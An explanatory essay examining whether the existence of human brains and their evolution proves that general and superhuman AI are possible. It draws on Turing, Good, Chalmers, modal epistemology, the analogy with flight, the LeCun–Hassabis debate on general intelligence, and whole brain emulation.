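# The human brain and evolution as evidence that general and superhuman AI are possible

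## The argument and its steps

The human brain is a physical organ that enables people to learn languages, prove theorems, raise children and solve kinds of problems that none of their ancestors faced. Natural selection produced it without planning. Many philosophers and computer scientists conclude from these facts that people can build machines with a similar breadth of ability, and some add that machines could go well beyond it. They treat the brain as an *existence proof*, an actual example of something that shows it is possible.

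The everyday version of the argument has two parts. The first is that brains think and are made of matter, so matter can think. The second is that if evolution, a blind process, could produce thinking matter, then engineers who know what they want should be able to do so too, and faster. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes much the same case for the second part. It says that evolution is slow, random and erratic, yet it produced human intelligence, so intelligent people with a plan should produce it much faster.

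That is a lot of argument for two sentences. Taken apart, it has five steps:

1. Human brains have general intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems, so general intelligence is physically possible.
3. A non-biological system could do the same work.
4. Evolution found general intelligence without foresight, so engineers can find it.
5. Human level is not the ceiling.

People can object to the argument at several steps. Someone who believes that the mind is partly non-physical will object to step 2. Someone who believes that evolution on Earth was extremely lucky may accept that a thinking machine could exist but doubt that engineers will ever find a way to build one, and so object to step 4. Not every step depends on the one before it. For example, the laws of nature might allow minds better than ours even if nobody could ever build one as good as ours.

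### What the words mean

*General intelligence* is the ability to learn and solve problems across a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. A program that can only play chess does not have it, even if it beats every grandmaster.

*Human-level AI* is an artificial system that matches people in virtually all cognitive tasks. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) gives a similar definition in a footnote. It adds that software is already far better than people in many fields, so a machine that caught up in all the others would not be uniformly human-level, with the possible exception of a close copy of a human brain in software. The term therefore sets a minimum. Many people use "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, for roughly the same thing. IBM's explainer *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* (Bergmann and Downie, 2024) defines it as a hypothetical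 stage at which an AI system can match or exceed human cognitive abilities across any task.

*Superhuman AI* exceeds the best humans across virtually all cognitive tasks. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) uses a finer scale, in which "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. This ranking assumes that a single measure of intelligence applies to all systems, which he admits many researchers doubt. Later in the paper he drops the assumption and restates the argument in terms of particular abilities, such as programming.

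For this argument, Chalmers also treats intelligence as purely a matter of behaviour. A machine that designs better drugs than any chemist counts as intelligent at drug design even if it is not conscious. This definition leaves out much of what people care about when they ask whether machines can think, but it keeps the argument to what a machine could do. He thinks machines with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were conscious.

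A *substrate* is the physical material in which a process runs, such as neurons or silicon chips. Step 3 is the claim that some other substrate could do the work that neurons do, without specifying which one. Chalmers stresses that the replacement need not be a digital computer, and that if the brain turned out to use some exotic quantum process, a machine using the same process would suffice.

### Four things that "can" might mean

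The word "possible" covers several different claims, and it is easy to slide from any of them to "likely". Eggs will do for examples.

A thing is *logically possible* if its description contains no contradiction. For example, an egg that rises when you let go of it is logically possible, even though gravity makes it physically impossible.

*Physical possibility* further requires that the laws of nature allow the thing, whether or not anyone could bring it about. For example, the laws governing its molecules allow a scrambled egg to sort itself back into yolk and white, though this is too unlikely to expect in practice.

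*Technological feasibility* is narrower still. Something is feasible in this sense if people could build it with knowledge and resources they could acquire. An omelette the size of a tennis court is feasible, even though someone would first have to make a large enough pan.

*Likelihood* concerns whether something will happen. It is very unlikely that anyone in your street will cook the tennis-court omelette this year, mostly for reasons other than the difficulty of the welding.

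Step 1 is a claim about what exists. Whatever exists is both logically and physically possible, so step 2 infers from the brain's existence that general intelligence is physically possible. Step 3 is also a claim about physical possibility, namely that the laws of nature allow some non-biological system to do what a brain does. It does not imply that anyone could work out the design. Technological feasibility comes in only at step 4, with the word "engineers". Step 5, as stated, is again about physical possibility, since it concerns where the limits of intelligence lie. People who fear or look forward to superhuman AI usually want to claim that engineers could build it, which requires a further argument about what engineers can do once they have reached human level.

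None of the five steps is about how likely AI is, and writers address that separately. Chalmers does so in the parentheses of his conclusion, "There will be AI (before long, absent defeaters)". He uses *defeater* to mean anything that stops intelligent beings from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a collective decision not to go ahead. If his argument works, it establishes that people will have the capacity to create AI, but not that they will use it. He takes "before long" to mean within centuries. His own guess in 2010 was bolder, though not bold by the standards of the field. He gave better than even odds of human-level AI before 2100, and said that he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

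### A short history

The comparison between building a mind and evolving one is about as old as the electronic computer. The mathematician Alan Turing (1950) was looking for a way to program a machine that could pass for a person in written conversation. He estimated that about sixty people, working at his own rate of a thousand digits a day and discarding none of their work, might write the whole program by hand in fifty years. That seemed slow, so he proposed building a "child machine" and educating it. Nobody would get the child machine right at the first attempt, so the experimenter would try one, see how well it learned, change it and try again.

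Turing saw this as a kind of evolution, in which the structure of the child machine corresponds to the hereditary material, changes to it correspond to mutations, and the experimenter's judgment corresponds to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than biological evolution, because survival of the fittest is a slow way to measure an advantage, and an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness need not wait for a random mutation to fix it. This comparison already contains step 4 in outline. Turing did not present it as a proof, and he opened the same section by warning that he had no very convincing positive arguments to offer.

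By 1951, Turing was also considering machines that would surpass humans. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012), a timeline of early ideas, quotes him as saying that machine thinking, once started, "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers".

The statistician I. J. Good (1962) used evolution to guess which part of building an intelligent machine is hardest. Our ancestors spent only about a million years of their evolution in human form, so he suggested that the main problem is perhaps to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, one "totally unable to play draughts". A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then probably be within reach, at many times the cost, and "the baby Newton and better" would cost a small percentage more. One could then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical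 one.

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good predicted that this would lead to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought that building the first such machine would require understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both.

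In *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1976) surveyed octopuses, crows, whales and elephants, and argued that the existence of several evolved intelligences gave grounds for "great confidence that we can achieve the same in short order". He thought weak hardware was holding the field back. He estimated that the computers of his day fell short of intelligent nervous systems by a factor of about a million, and thought engineers could close the gap in a decade.

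*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a note dated seventeen days after the essay, objects that the ideas then current in AI might fall short even with a billion times the processing power. The note, from a file that bears the initials of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, also gives the opinion that existing computers could reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. Both sides assumed that a machine could reach that level, but they disagreed over whether AI lacked hardware or ideas.

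Over the following decades, most of the discussion took place outside universities, in popular books and on internet forums, which Chalmers regretted. His 2010 paper laid out the reasoning as premises and conclusions so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He argued for human-level AI both from the prospect of simulating a brain and from evolution. He then argued for superhuman AI on the grounds that most methods of creating intelligence can be improved to create greater intelligence.

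Shulman and Bostrom replied two years later in the same journal. They read Moravec and Chalmers as claiming that human-level AI is "not just possible but feasible within this century", and asked how far the evolutionary record supports this claim. They worried that any beings who ask the question will find that intelligence evolved on their own planet, no matter how rarely it evolves.

### The comparison with flight

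Moravec's essay also makes the comparison with flight that people still use most often. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before anyone built an aeroplane. Within a few decades of building the first ones, people had far surpassed biological flight. By analogy, the brain is the living example of intelligence, and an artificial version made from a different material could work and then overtake it.

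Aircraft also fly by different means from birds, and imitating birds too closely had slowed people down. According to Engines of Our Ingenuity, a University of Houston series on the history of technology, most early designs were ornithopters, machines that flap their wings. A flapping wing has to lift and propel at once, which birds do with very complex motions that nobody could reproduce. Early aeroplanes also lacked vertical tails because birds have none, but the aeroplanes could not correct their direction quickly and constantly the way birds do. Ford (2019), in the abstract of a talk on AI and flight, credits the Wright brothers with asking different questions, about lift, stability and the dynamics of turning in air. Ford thinks that AI researchers made much the same mistake in imitating human conversation as ornithopter builders made with feathers.

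The Wrights' "other means" still drew on birds, though. According to the forum post *Brains, planes, blimps, and algorithms*, they spent a lot of time studying birds, tested models of lift in wind tunnels, and built gliders based on what they learned. They kept the wing but gave up the flapping. This history shows that engineers have to find out which parts of the natural example matter, which the Wrights could not learn just from the fact that birds exist.

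Moravec also drew a lesson about power, writing that flight with a weak engine is "heartbreakingly difficult", whereas "with enough power (on good authority!) a shingle will fly". Kokotajlo's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, the fullest treatment of the comparison, also discusses power. Kokotajlo had an assistant collect figures on the power and weight of historical engines, and found that powered flight arrived at around the time when engines matched bird muscle in power for their weight. In his view, insight and experiment decided who invented the aeroplane but had little effect on which decade it was invented in. He adds that aeroplanes turned out not to need birds' energy efficiency or their ability to soar, flap or take off from rough ground.

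That list also shows one way the comparison can mislead. Aeroplanes fly faster than birds and carry heavier loads, which is what people wanted from them, but they are worse at many other things, such as landing on a branch. Superhuman AI, as defined above, would have to exceed people at virtually everything, and no aircraft exceeds birds that broadly. Flight is therefore a good example of a machine overtaking nature in the respects its builders chose, but a much weaker example of a machine overtaking nature in almost every respect.

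Another objection is that a computer model of something may not do what the thing itself does. An aeroplane flies, but a computer model of one lifts nobody off the ground. The Conversation's *The modern phlogiston* makes this case against all attempts to reach general intelligence by computing. It argues that nobody who studied fire or flight expected a computed model to be the same as the natural thing, yet researchers expect this of a computed mind. The history of aviation cannot settle whether thinking is more like flying, where the simulation leaves something out, or more like arithmetic, where simulating a sum produces a real sum.

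Lastly, people chose the example of flight knowing how it turned out. Kokotajlo calls the precedent of birds and planes weak evidence that very capable AI will arrive once artificial networks match the human brain in size and training time. He would like to see a proper survey of cases where people tried to design something with an obvious counterpart in nature, to find out whether flight was typical.

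## What a single example of intelligence proves

Whatever is actual is possible. If it is raining in Leeds, then it can rain in Leeds. In modal logic, the branch of logic that deals with possibility and necessity, this rule is p → ◇p, where ◇ means "it is possible that". Hardly anyone disputes it, and it is the only logical rule an "existence proof" needs. Step 2 of the argument requires only this rule and the premise that brains are physical.

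The rule is safe because it covers only the case as it occurred. In this case, a lump of living cells grew in a womb, stayed connected to a body, and spent its first two decades among people who talked to it. If we leave details out of that description, what remains is still possible, since any thinking lump of cells is also a thinking thing. But if we replace details with different ones, the rule no longer guarantees that the result is possible. For example, somebody has rowed across the Atlantic, so it is possible to cross the Atlantic in a boat, and possible to cross it at all. That crossing doesn't show whether anyone could do it in a bathtub.

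The existence of people proves that some physical thing can have general intelligence. To conclude that a computer can have it too, you need another premise about how computers resemble brains.

### Learning what is possible from similar things

People know that many things could happen that never have. You know the mug on your desk could break, for example, although it never has. *Similarity and Possibility* (Roca-Royes, 2017) proposes that such knowledge comes from what has happened to similar things. Other mugs have broken, and yours is like them in the ways that matter.

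In *Inductive Knowability of the Modal* (2023), Roca-Royes works through the steps of this reasoning, which can be illustrated with a mug. Someone else's ceramic mug broke, so that mug could break. Nature is uniform, so ceramic mugs in general can break. Your mug is ceramic, so it can break too. Roca-Royes calls the broken mug an *epistemic counterpart* of yours, because you can learn about yours from what happened to it. The shared property, being ceramic, is an *epistemic anchor*. She writes that, by the same reasoning, we know we could survive a six-hour cardiac arrest, because somebody has.

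A shared property can serve as an anchor only if the ability depends on it. Suppose your neighbour's red bicycle once carried two adults and you wonder whether yours could. It helps if your frame has the same steel tubing, but the colour is irrelevant. To tell which properties matter, you need some idea of why the neighbour's bicycle held up. You also need to know that your bicycle has the anchor before you test it. So it doesn't help to say that a computer would be intelligent if it processed information just as an intelligent brain does, when the question is whether a computer could ever do that.

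The method gives no answer without a suitable anchor. Roca-Royes's main example is a naturally purple cow, which she borrows from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. No known cow or other mammal is naturally purple. Purple animals are so distantly related to cows that the relevant similarity is little more than being an animal, which is not enough to support conclusions about the colour of cows. A purple cow may be possible, but she concludes that, on present evidence, nobody can know by this method whether it is.

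If a purple calf were born tomorrow, it would be easy to judge whether its brown sister could have been purple. Even without any purple cows, Roca-Royes thinks it would be enough if about 80% of furred mammal species had purple members, and also had members in every colour that cows do come in, because "being a furred mammal" would then be a decent anchor for the judgement. People can sometimes produce such evidence themselves. For thinking machines, an artificial part that did the job of a piece of nervous system would be evidence of this kind. AI programs that already work are also such evidence, as far as their abilities go.

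### Stricter rules

Van Inwagen is more pessimistic. Hawke (2009), in *Van Inwagen's modal skepticism*, defends his view that people have a lot of everyday knowledge about what is possible but cannot justify the philosophically interesting claims, which lie far from it. Hawke's later chapter *Can Modal Skepticism Defeat Humean Skepticism?* keeps severe limits on belief in "exotic" possibilities. According to Feng (2019), in *Can Enumerative Induction Be Defended by Modal Scepticism and Modal Empiricism?*, Hawke allows four rules:

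1. If it is reasonable to believe that something is so, it is reasonable to believe that it is possible.
2. If the best explanation of an established fact includes the claim that something is possible, it is reasonable to believe that claim.
3. If one object could have a property and another object appears relevantly similar, it is reasonable to believe that the other object could have it too.
4. If two situations are each possible and independent of each other, it is reasonable to believe that both could occur together.

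Hawke rejects a looser rule called *property recombination*, under which any object that could exist could have any property that something could have. In his counterexample, Barbara Bush existed and someone was Barack Obama's mother, but Barbara Bush could not have been his mother, at least if no one could have had different parents.

The quickest argument for thinking machines has the same form. Computers exist and general intelligence exists, so a computer could have general intelligence. Anyone who finds this convincing ought to find the argument about Barbara Bush equally convincing. A better argument would need Hawke's rule about similar objects or his rule about explanations.

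Feng thinks Hawke's rules are too strict. It seems reasonable to believe that a person could live to 150, or that a lump of pure gold could weigh 10,000 kilograms, but Feng argues that none of the four rules allows either belief. The gold example seems persuasive, but it only involves more of a familiar material, and we have a fair idea of why a larger lump would still hold together. A larger human brain might be comparable. A silicon brain would be made of a different material, so a sceptic could accept the gold example and still have doubts about a silicon brain.

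A sceptic who accepts all of Hawke's rules still has not shown that thinking machines are impossible. The rules are about which possibilities it is reasonable to believe in, and a purple cow might be possible even if nobody has reason to believe that it is.

These philosophers mostly discuss *metaphysical* possibility, which is compatibility with the natures of things. On the usual view, this is wider than physical possibility. Feng's example is travel faster than light, which is metaphysically possible but physically impossible. The difference matters little here, because reasoning from similar things relies on the uniformity of nature. If the neighbour's bicycle carried two people under the actual laws of physics, a relevantly similar bicycle could do so under the same laws.

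### From the skull to a computer program

Suppose someone starts with an ordinary human brain and moves in steps to a brain grown in a vat, an artificial network of neuron-like parts, and finally a program on a digital computer. Each step loses something the human brain had, so each needs a premise that the loss doesn't matter.

We need no further premise to conclude that intelligence was possible in human brains that have already existed. Extending that conclusion to the next baby born means assuming that its brain will be similar to earlier ones, though only a very determined sceptic would object.

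A brain grown in a vat would have the same kind of cells as a human brain but no womb, body or childhood. The argument that it could be generally intelligent assumes that intelligence depends on a brain's present state, and that a brain can reach that state without the usual history. The first assumption is easy to accept. Intelligence in Chalmers's behavioural sense doesn't require a particular history, unlike being a medieval castle, which requires having been built in the Middle Ages. The second assumption is less certain. A brain that nobody ever spoke to might never learn to reason about much, in which case the vat would need to include a convincing imitation of a body and a society.

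The artificial network also contains no living material, so one has to assume that a neuron contributes to thought through its effects on other cells, and that a non-living part could have the same effects. This is an instance of *multiple realizability*, the claim that different physical systems can produce the same mental capacity. If an artificial part affected its neighbours exactly as a neuron does, little would have changed except the material. But the units in an ordinary artificial neural network are far simpler, and typically just add up weighted inputs and pass on a number. Anyone who reasons from the brain to such a network must also assume that the missing detail makes no difference, or that something else can make up for it.

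A program may involve no physical network, only a processor changing numbers in memory that describe the states of a simulated one. The extra premise is that calculating in steps, with rounded numbers, reproduces whatever made the network intelligent. This premise requires that an approximation be enough, because no program can follow even a real double pendulum exactly for long.

Someone who is 90% sure of each of these three premises, given the ones before it, should be about 73% sure of all three (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). They should be at least that sure that a program could have general intelligence, because a program might have it without resembling a brain.

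The similarity argument is weaker for most AI projects, because their developers aren't trying to copy brains. A program written from scratch may share nothing with a brain except the tasks its designers want it to do. Those tasks can't be the basis for the comparison, since nobody knows in advance whether the program will do them. The brain still shows that some physical thing can do the tasks, but we need other evidence to say that this program could.

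Hawke's rule about explanations offers the best hope of supporting the premises. If the best explanation of how people solve problems is mainly about which neurons signal to which, and when, and chemistry matters only as the means of signalling, then it is reasonable to believe that other means of signalling could work as well. If the explanation instead depends on some peculiarity of living cells that nothing else could imitate, the argument would show only that intelligence could be produced in living tissue, such as a brain grown in a vat.

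### Alike in some respects and different in others

Some critics reject the existence proof outright. They argue that a computer running a program is fundamentally different from a brain, and that the existence of one thing cannot show that a fundamentally different thing is possible. They also argue that people who worry about AI face a dilemma, because a machine just like a human mind would be no more worrying than a clever person with access to a library, and the human example is no evidence that a fundamentally different machine is possible.

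The critics are right about the logic. The existence of intelligent brains doesn't by itself prove that computers can be intelligent, and people who write as though it did have left out a premise. The weak point in the critics' argument is the word "fundamentally". An hourglass and a quartz watch differ in their materials, their moving parts and the physics that drives them, but you can time a boiled egg with either because something in each changes at a steady rate. The premise needed to answer the critics is similar: general intelligence depends on how a system's parts affect one another, and parts made of another material could affect one another in the same way. This is a substantial claim about brains, and it could turn out to be wrong, but it doesn't require brains and computers to be alike in general.

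The dilemma fails for a similar reason. A handwritten manuscript and a text file can contain the same novel, but only the file is easy to search, copy in a second, and send to a thousand people. In the same way, a machine could share with brains whatever produces intelligence and yet, unlike them, be easy to copy or alter. People who worry about AI do need separate evidence for those differences, but much of it consists of ordinary facts about computers.

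Even if the objection succeeded, it would only remove one argument for the possibility of thinking machines, without showing that they are impossible. Engineers usually try a simulation to see whether it works, rather than assuming it must fail until someone proves otherwise.

### An answer without a method

In mathematics, a *constructive* proof that something exists supplies an example, or at least a way of finding one. A *non-constructive* proof shows that an example must exist without producing it.

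A famous non-constructive proof shows that an irrational number raised to an irrational power can be rational. Irrational numbers are numbers, such as √2, that don't equal any fraction of whole numbers. If √2 to the power of √2 is rational, it is an example. If it is irrational, raising it to the power of √2 gives another example, because the exponents multiply to 2 and √2 squared is 2, which is rational. The proof shows that one of these two examples must work, but not which one.

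The brain is a constructive proof that some physical system has general intelligence, because it is an example of one, but it is at most a nonconstructive proof that some computer program does. Even if you grant every premise needed to get from the brain to a program, you would know only that an intelligent program exists, and you would have no idea where to look for it. A program is a finite string of ones and zeros, and there are more than 10^300 such strings with just 1,000 digits. Most useful programs are much longer.

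Having an example of something does not give you a method for producing it. If somebody tells you that 8051 is 83 × 97, you can check it in a minute. That proves 8051 can be factored, but it doesn't teach you how to factor 8633. In the same way, parents produce new human brains without learning how to design one.

Still, the brain has an advantage over the proof about irrational numbers because people can open it up and study it. It also gives engineers some reassurance that the problem has a solution. Unlike the people who tried to build perpetual motion machines, someone who tries to build a system with general intelligence is not attempting something the laws of nature forbid, although they might be wrong about the material or not find the design in their lifetime.

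### Is the human brain really general?

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued publicly about the word "general". Yann LeCun, who won computer science's Turing Award for his work on neural networks, had said on a podcast that there is no such thing as general intelligence. According to The Decoder's article *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, he thinks the term really stands for human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. He pointed to chess, which people play terribly compared with machines because they lack the memory to explore the branching possibilities. He also cited Moravec's paradox, the observation that computers could do calculus decades ago while robots still cannot do what any cat can.

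Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in what it learns. But he called brains "extremely general", because in theory such an architecture could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He considers the human brain approximately a *Turing machine*, an idealised computer that can carry out any computation if it has the right program and unlimited memory. He also found it amazing that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

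Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors set out the opposing case in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that people call human intelligence general only because they define generality in human terms. Evolution made people good at what they needed to survive, and people can't perceive their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess compared with other people, but the co-authors do not consider him objectively good at it, because writing a program that beats him is no longer difficult. Some animals echolocate at a level people cannot match.

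Goldfeder and colleagues also distinguish *universal intelligence* from general intelligence as Hassabis appears to use the term. Universal intelligence, as Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define it, is the ability to act intelligently across all computable environments. General intelligence is the ability to adapt to any computable task, given enough time and other resources. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people have neither. They doubt that brains are approximately Turing machines, and think it would hardly matter if they were, because people's finite memory, time and attention limit them to a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

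The comparison to a Turing machine seems to give Hassabis's argument little support. A cheap laptop is also approximately a Turing machine, and nobody thinks a new laptop has general intelligence. A machine that can run any program can't necessarily come up with the right one from experience.

Chess is also weak evidence for LeCun. It shows that people fall far short of the best possible play, but the fact that they can learn it at all, though humans did not evolve to play it, counts in favour of their being able to learn a very wide range of tasks, including new ones. A species that can learn chess, plumbing and advanced mathematics has considerable breadth, even if some machine is better at each of them.

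Humans can learn to solve only a tiny fraction of all possible problems, but that fraction tells us very little about how many useful problems they can learn to solve. A panel of thirty switches, for example, has about a billion settings. If a rule assigns yes or no to every setting, the number of possible rules is 2 to the power of about a billion, which has more than 300 million digits. Nearly all of these rules have no pattern, so learning one would mean memorising about a billion separate answers, which no human could do and probably no one would want to do.

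### The no-free-lunch theorem

Both sides accept a mathematical result called the *no-free-lunch theorem*. Goldfeder and colleagues, citing Wolpert and Macready, describe it as the finding that no single learning algorithm or optimisation strategy works best for every problem. A version of the theorem about learning can be proved with a simple example about mushrooms.

Two foragers have seen three mushrooms tested. Two brown ones were edible and a red one was poisonous. One brown and one red mushroom are left. The sensible forager predicts that the brown one is edible and the red one poisonous, while the contrary forager predicts the reverse. Each remaining mushroom could be edible or poisonous, so there are four possible outcomes, all consistent with what the foragers have seen.

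| Brown mushroom | Red mushroom | Sensible forager | Contrary forager |
|---|---|---|---|
| edible | edible | 1 right | 1 right |
| edible | poisonous | 2 right | 0 right |
| poisonous | edible | 0 right | 2 right |
| poisonous | poisonous | 1 right | 1 right |
| **Average** | | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

Averaged over all four cases, both foragers score 50%, the same as a forager who tossed a coin. This would be true however many mushrooms were left. Any particular mushroom is edible in half of the possible cases and poisonous in the other half, so whatever you predict about it is right in half of them. Past experience doesn't help, because every case fits it equally well.

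You would rather eat with the sensible forager because mushrooms of the same kind tend to have the same effects in real woods, while the average gives equal weight to every way the mushrooms could turn out. A learner does better than chance only if its assumptions suit the world it is in.

LeCun can conclude from this that no learner is good at everything, so people must be specialised in some sense, as Hassabis has already conceded. But the theorem doesn't show how specialised they are. "Brown mushrooms in this wood are edible" is a narrow assumption, while "things that look alike tend to behave alike" is a very broad one that is useful for mushrooms, medicines and second-hand cars. Someone who relied on the broad assumption would still score 50% over all possible worlds, but might be able to learn nearly anything that people care about in this one. Finding out how broad human learning is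 requires looking at what people learn. The theorem also applies to every learner, so it is no reason to think that machines must be narrower than people.

### If LeCun is right

If LeCun is right that human intelligence is a bundle of specialised abilities, then the brain is not an example of an intelligence that can adapt to anything. It still shows that a physical system can do what people can do, and can quickly learn what people can quickly learn. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that people can accomplish or rapidly pick up a wide range of incredible things.

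This weaker claim is enough for human-level AI, which by definition only has to match people in virtually all cognitive tasks. Hassabis's goal also requires the premise that different people's abilities would fit together in a single system. Kahn (2026), in *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*, reported that at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 Hassabis defined artificial general intelligence as a system with all the cognitive capabilities that humans have, including those of the greatest scientists and artists. People meet this very high standard collectively, but no single brain has had the abilities of both Einstein and Beethoven.

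The paper from LeCun's own group proposes *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, which could adapt to exceed people at any task they can do and learn useful tasks they can't. At Davos, by Kahn's account, LeCun disputed the idea that large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, could reach humanlike intelligence. He thinks reaching it will take a completely different approach, and has founded a company to pursue one.

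If LeCun is right about specialisation, engineers may have a harder job, because there might be no single trick behind human intelligence for them to discover. They would then have to reproduce many abilities that evolution tuned separately. Goldfeder and colleagues describe the brain as a system of systems and doubt that any single system could adapt as people do. They also warn that training one model on many tasks can make it worse at some of them, and conclude that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold the laundry. But a machine can have specialised parts, as the brain does in LeCun's picture, and to match people it only has to do each task about as well as they do.

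## Emulating a brain on a computer

A *whole brain emulation* is a computer simulation of a brain that is detailed enough to reproduce the brain's approximate behaviour. Unlike a program written from scratch, it would have a lot in common with a brain. Its makers would not need to understand intelligence, just as someone can photocopy a French novel without knowing French.

Chalmers bases one of his two arguments for human-level AI on this idea:

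1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Before long, people will have the capacity to emulate it.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

As before, "before long" means within centuries, and a defeater is anything that stops people from using this capacity.

### Why Chalmers accepts the premises

Chalmers defines a machine as a complex system of parts that obey laws and affect one another in lawful ways. Hearts and kidneys seem to be machines in this sense, and he sees no reason to make an exception for the brain. This conflicts most clearly with the dualist view that something non-physical affects what neurons do. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he finds little evidence that anything non-physical influences behaviour in a way that couldn't be emulated. He doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

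He gives two reasons to expect that people will be able to emulate the brain. First, a computer can in principle simulate microscopic physical processes to any accuracy, and a close enough simulation of everything in a brain would be an emulation of it. Second, scientists keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines, with no limit in sight.

The argument from microscopic physics supports only the claim that emulating a brain is physically possible. It would hold even if the computer had to be the size of Jupiter. "Before long" is a claim about technological feasibility, so it depends on scientific progress continuing and on a much coarser simulation being good enough. Someone who agrees with Roger Penrose that no computation can reproduce what the brain does would reject the argument's premise.

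The claim that an emulation would be AI is close to true by definition. An emulation reproduces approximate patterns of human behaviour, and Chalmers counts only behaviour, including dispositions to behave, as intelligence in his argument. This lets him set aside the objection, which he attributes to John Searle and Ned Block, that an emulation might have no mind. Including dispositions makes the standard stricter, because an emulation would have to answer questions that nobody had asked before, which a recording of a clever conversation can't do.

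### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

All this assumes multiple realizability, the view that different physical states can produce the same mental state, so the material doesn't matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* gives pain as a common example, since many philosophers have held that very different physical states can produce the same pain. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Hilary Putnam was the first to argue for multiple realizability, in 1967. He thought that mammals, reptiles and molluscs could all be hungry or in pain, but that their brains were so different that they were unlikely to share a kind of brain state. For example, mammals have a cortex and reptiles don't.

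The animals Putnam cited all have neurons, though, so they are poor evidence about silicon. Later philosophers also cited the likelihood of artificial intelligence as a reason to believe in multiple realizability. Using that reason here would be circular, because the emulation argument is supposed to show that artificial intelligence is possible.

In a well-known thought experiment, a surgeon replaces one neuron in your brain with a tiny electronic part that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have. The neighbouring cells receive the same signals as before, so they behave as before, and so do the cells they signal to and, eventually, your muscles. The surgeon then replaces the rest of your neurons one at a time. No single replacement changes anything outside the new part, so you should still be able to talk normally after the last of about 86 billion replacements,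 when your brain has no living neurons left.

Philosophers mostly use this story to ask whether consciousness would fade during the replacement. In *Mind Uploading*, Chalmers (2014) mentions gradual replacement as something people might one day do to match the speed and capacity of non-biological systems. To show that AI is possible, only the patient's behaviour matters, and the story assumes that it stays the same. But the story also assumes that suitable parts could exist, and gives no reason to believe this.

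In *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, the philosopher Rosa Cao (2022) doubts that the material can vary so freely. Putnam thought it "overwhelmingly probable" that different physical states realize the same psychological property in different creatures. Cao argues that this is much less likely than it seemed, because what a thing has to do limits what it can be made of. For example, far fewer materials work for a frying pan than for a doorstop, which can be made of almost anything.

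Besides firing all-or-nothing electrical pulses, neurons release chemicals that change how other cells respond, sometimes at a distance. Some release nitric oxide, a gas that passes through cell membranes. Neurons also grow new connections, lose old ones, and exchange signals with glia, the brain's other main type of cell. An electronic part that did all of this would have to take in and release the right molecules in the right places, and anything that could do that might have to be a neuron.

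This is a serious problem for the surgeon, whose parts have to work alongside living cells, but less so for an emulation, where all the cells are simulated. When a simulated neuron releases nitric oxide, the program has to calculate which other simulated cells the gas reaches and how it affects them, but no real gas is needed. Cao's objection therefore gives someone building an emulation more things to model. That could make the job enormously harder, but it would rule out emulation only if at least one of those things were impossible to model well enough.

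Cao is also writing about mental states in general, and someone can consistently think that only living tissue can be in pain and that a computer can do algebra. Some of a neuron's processes just keep it alive, and a simulated neuron doesn't need them. But Cao is probably right that these processes are hard to separate from the brain's signalling, which matters to anyone who hopes to emulate a brain from its wiring and a simple model of a neuron. People can test whether the wiring and a simple model are enough, starting with very small brains.

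### How to make an emulation

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. While the animal is alive, researchers record the activity of its neurons, for example with fluorescent molecules that light up when a cell is active. They may also use light to switch particular neurons on or off and observe how the others respond. After the animal dies, researchers fix its brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, and image each slice with an electron microscope. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a *connectome*, a map of which neurons connect to which.

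Researchers then build a model of the neurons. In the simplest commonly used kind, the *leaky integrate-and-fire* neuron, each cell adds up its incoming signals and fires when the total, which decays over time, reaches a threshold. More detailed models simulate the flow of charged particles through the cell's membrane. The researchers adjust the strengths of the connections and other unknown quantities until the model's activity resembles the recordings. Then they run the model and either compare its activity with recordings they held back or connect it to a simulated body to see how it behaves.

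Electron microscopy gives very little information about the molecules at a synapse, the junction where one neuron signals to another. These molecules help determine how strong the synapse's effect is, so a map of every connection in a brain could still leave the strengths of those connections unknown.

Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for models that reproduce the brain's outputs through the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. They call a model that only matches the outputs a simulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. It might imitate the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary doesn't mention, it would probably make one up. An emulation of the writer's brain would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

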